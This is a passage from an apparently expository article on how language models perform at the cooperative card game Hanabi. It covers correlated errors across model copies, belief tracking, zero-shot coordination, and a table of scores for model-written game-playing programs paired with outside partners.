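Opus 5.5 makes about a third as many errors as GPT-5.4-mini, but three copies of it are all wrong more than half as often as three copies of GPT-5.4-mini. Most of its errors are ones that every copy makes. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a hinted teammate, three other copies all did too in 78% of cases. Giving it 13 times as many reasoning tokens did not improve its accuracy on these teammates. Combining four different Claude models lowered the rate at which all the models were wrong to 7.5%, although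 they were less accurate on average than Opus 5.5.

### Language models as Hanabi players

Reading a transcript is easier than keeping track of everyone's knowledge through a whole game. Ramesh and colleagues tested models from 2025 in two settings. In the first, the prompt listed the colours and ranks still possible for every card, given the hints so far. In the second, the models had to work out for themselves what each player knew and keep notes for their next turn. Four of the best models scored 2.7 points lower on average in the second setting, with drops ranging from 1.2 for o3 to about 3.7 for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

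The same models coped better with unfamiliar partners than programs such as SAD do. Teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 points and teams of Grok 3 Mini 14.9, and replacing one o4-mini player with Grok 3 Mini raised the score by about 1.7 points. Each result comes from only ten games per team size.

Newer models still have trouble when they choose moves by reasoning in text. In a small Hanabi variant, *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found that they scored far below a program trained by reinforcement learning, which scored 7.7 points.

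Language models do better when they write a program to play the game. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) tested such programs over six runs per model, with 1,024 games per pairing. Some models used the first level of the H-group conventions, a published system popular with experienced players. The last two columns show scores with two outside partners, one of the human-like programs from Dizdarević and colleagues' challenge and a program called Will-Hanabi.

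| Model | Conventions | With itself | With another run's program | With the human-like program | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None supplied | 21.93 | 18.74 | 15.53 | 7.42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | None supplied | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| Claude Opus 5 | H-group | 20.05 | 19.09 | 17.75 | 18.21 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | H-group | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scores highest with itself and lowest with each of the two outside partners, while Claude Fable 5.1 loses less than two points when paired with Will-Hanabi. The conventions probably explain much of this, although the models differ too. If a program and a stranger follow the same published convention, the program can work with the stranger without reasoning about what the stranger knows. These scores are therefore better evidence of compatible conventions than of an ability to track a partner's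 beliefs.
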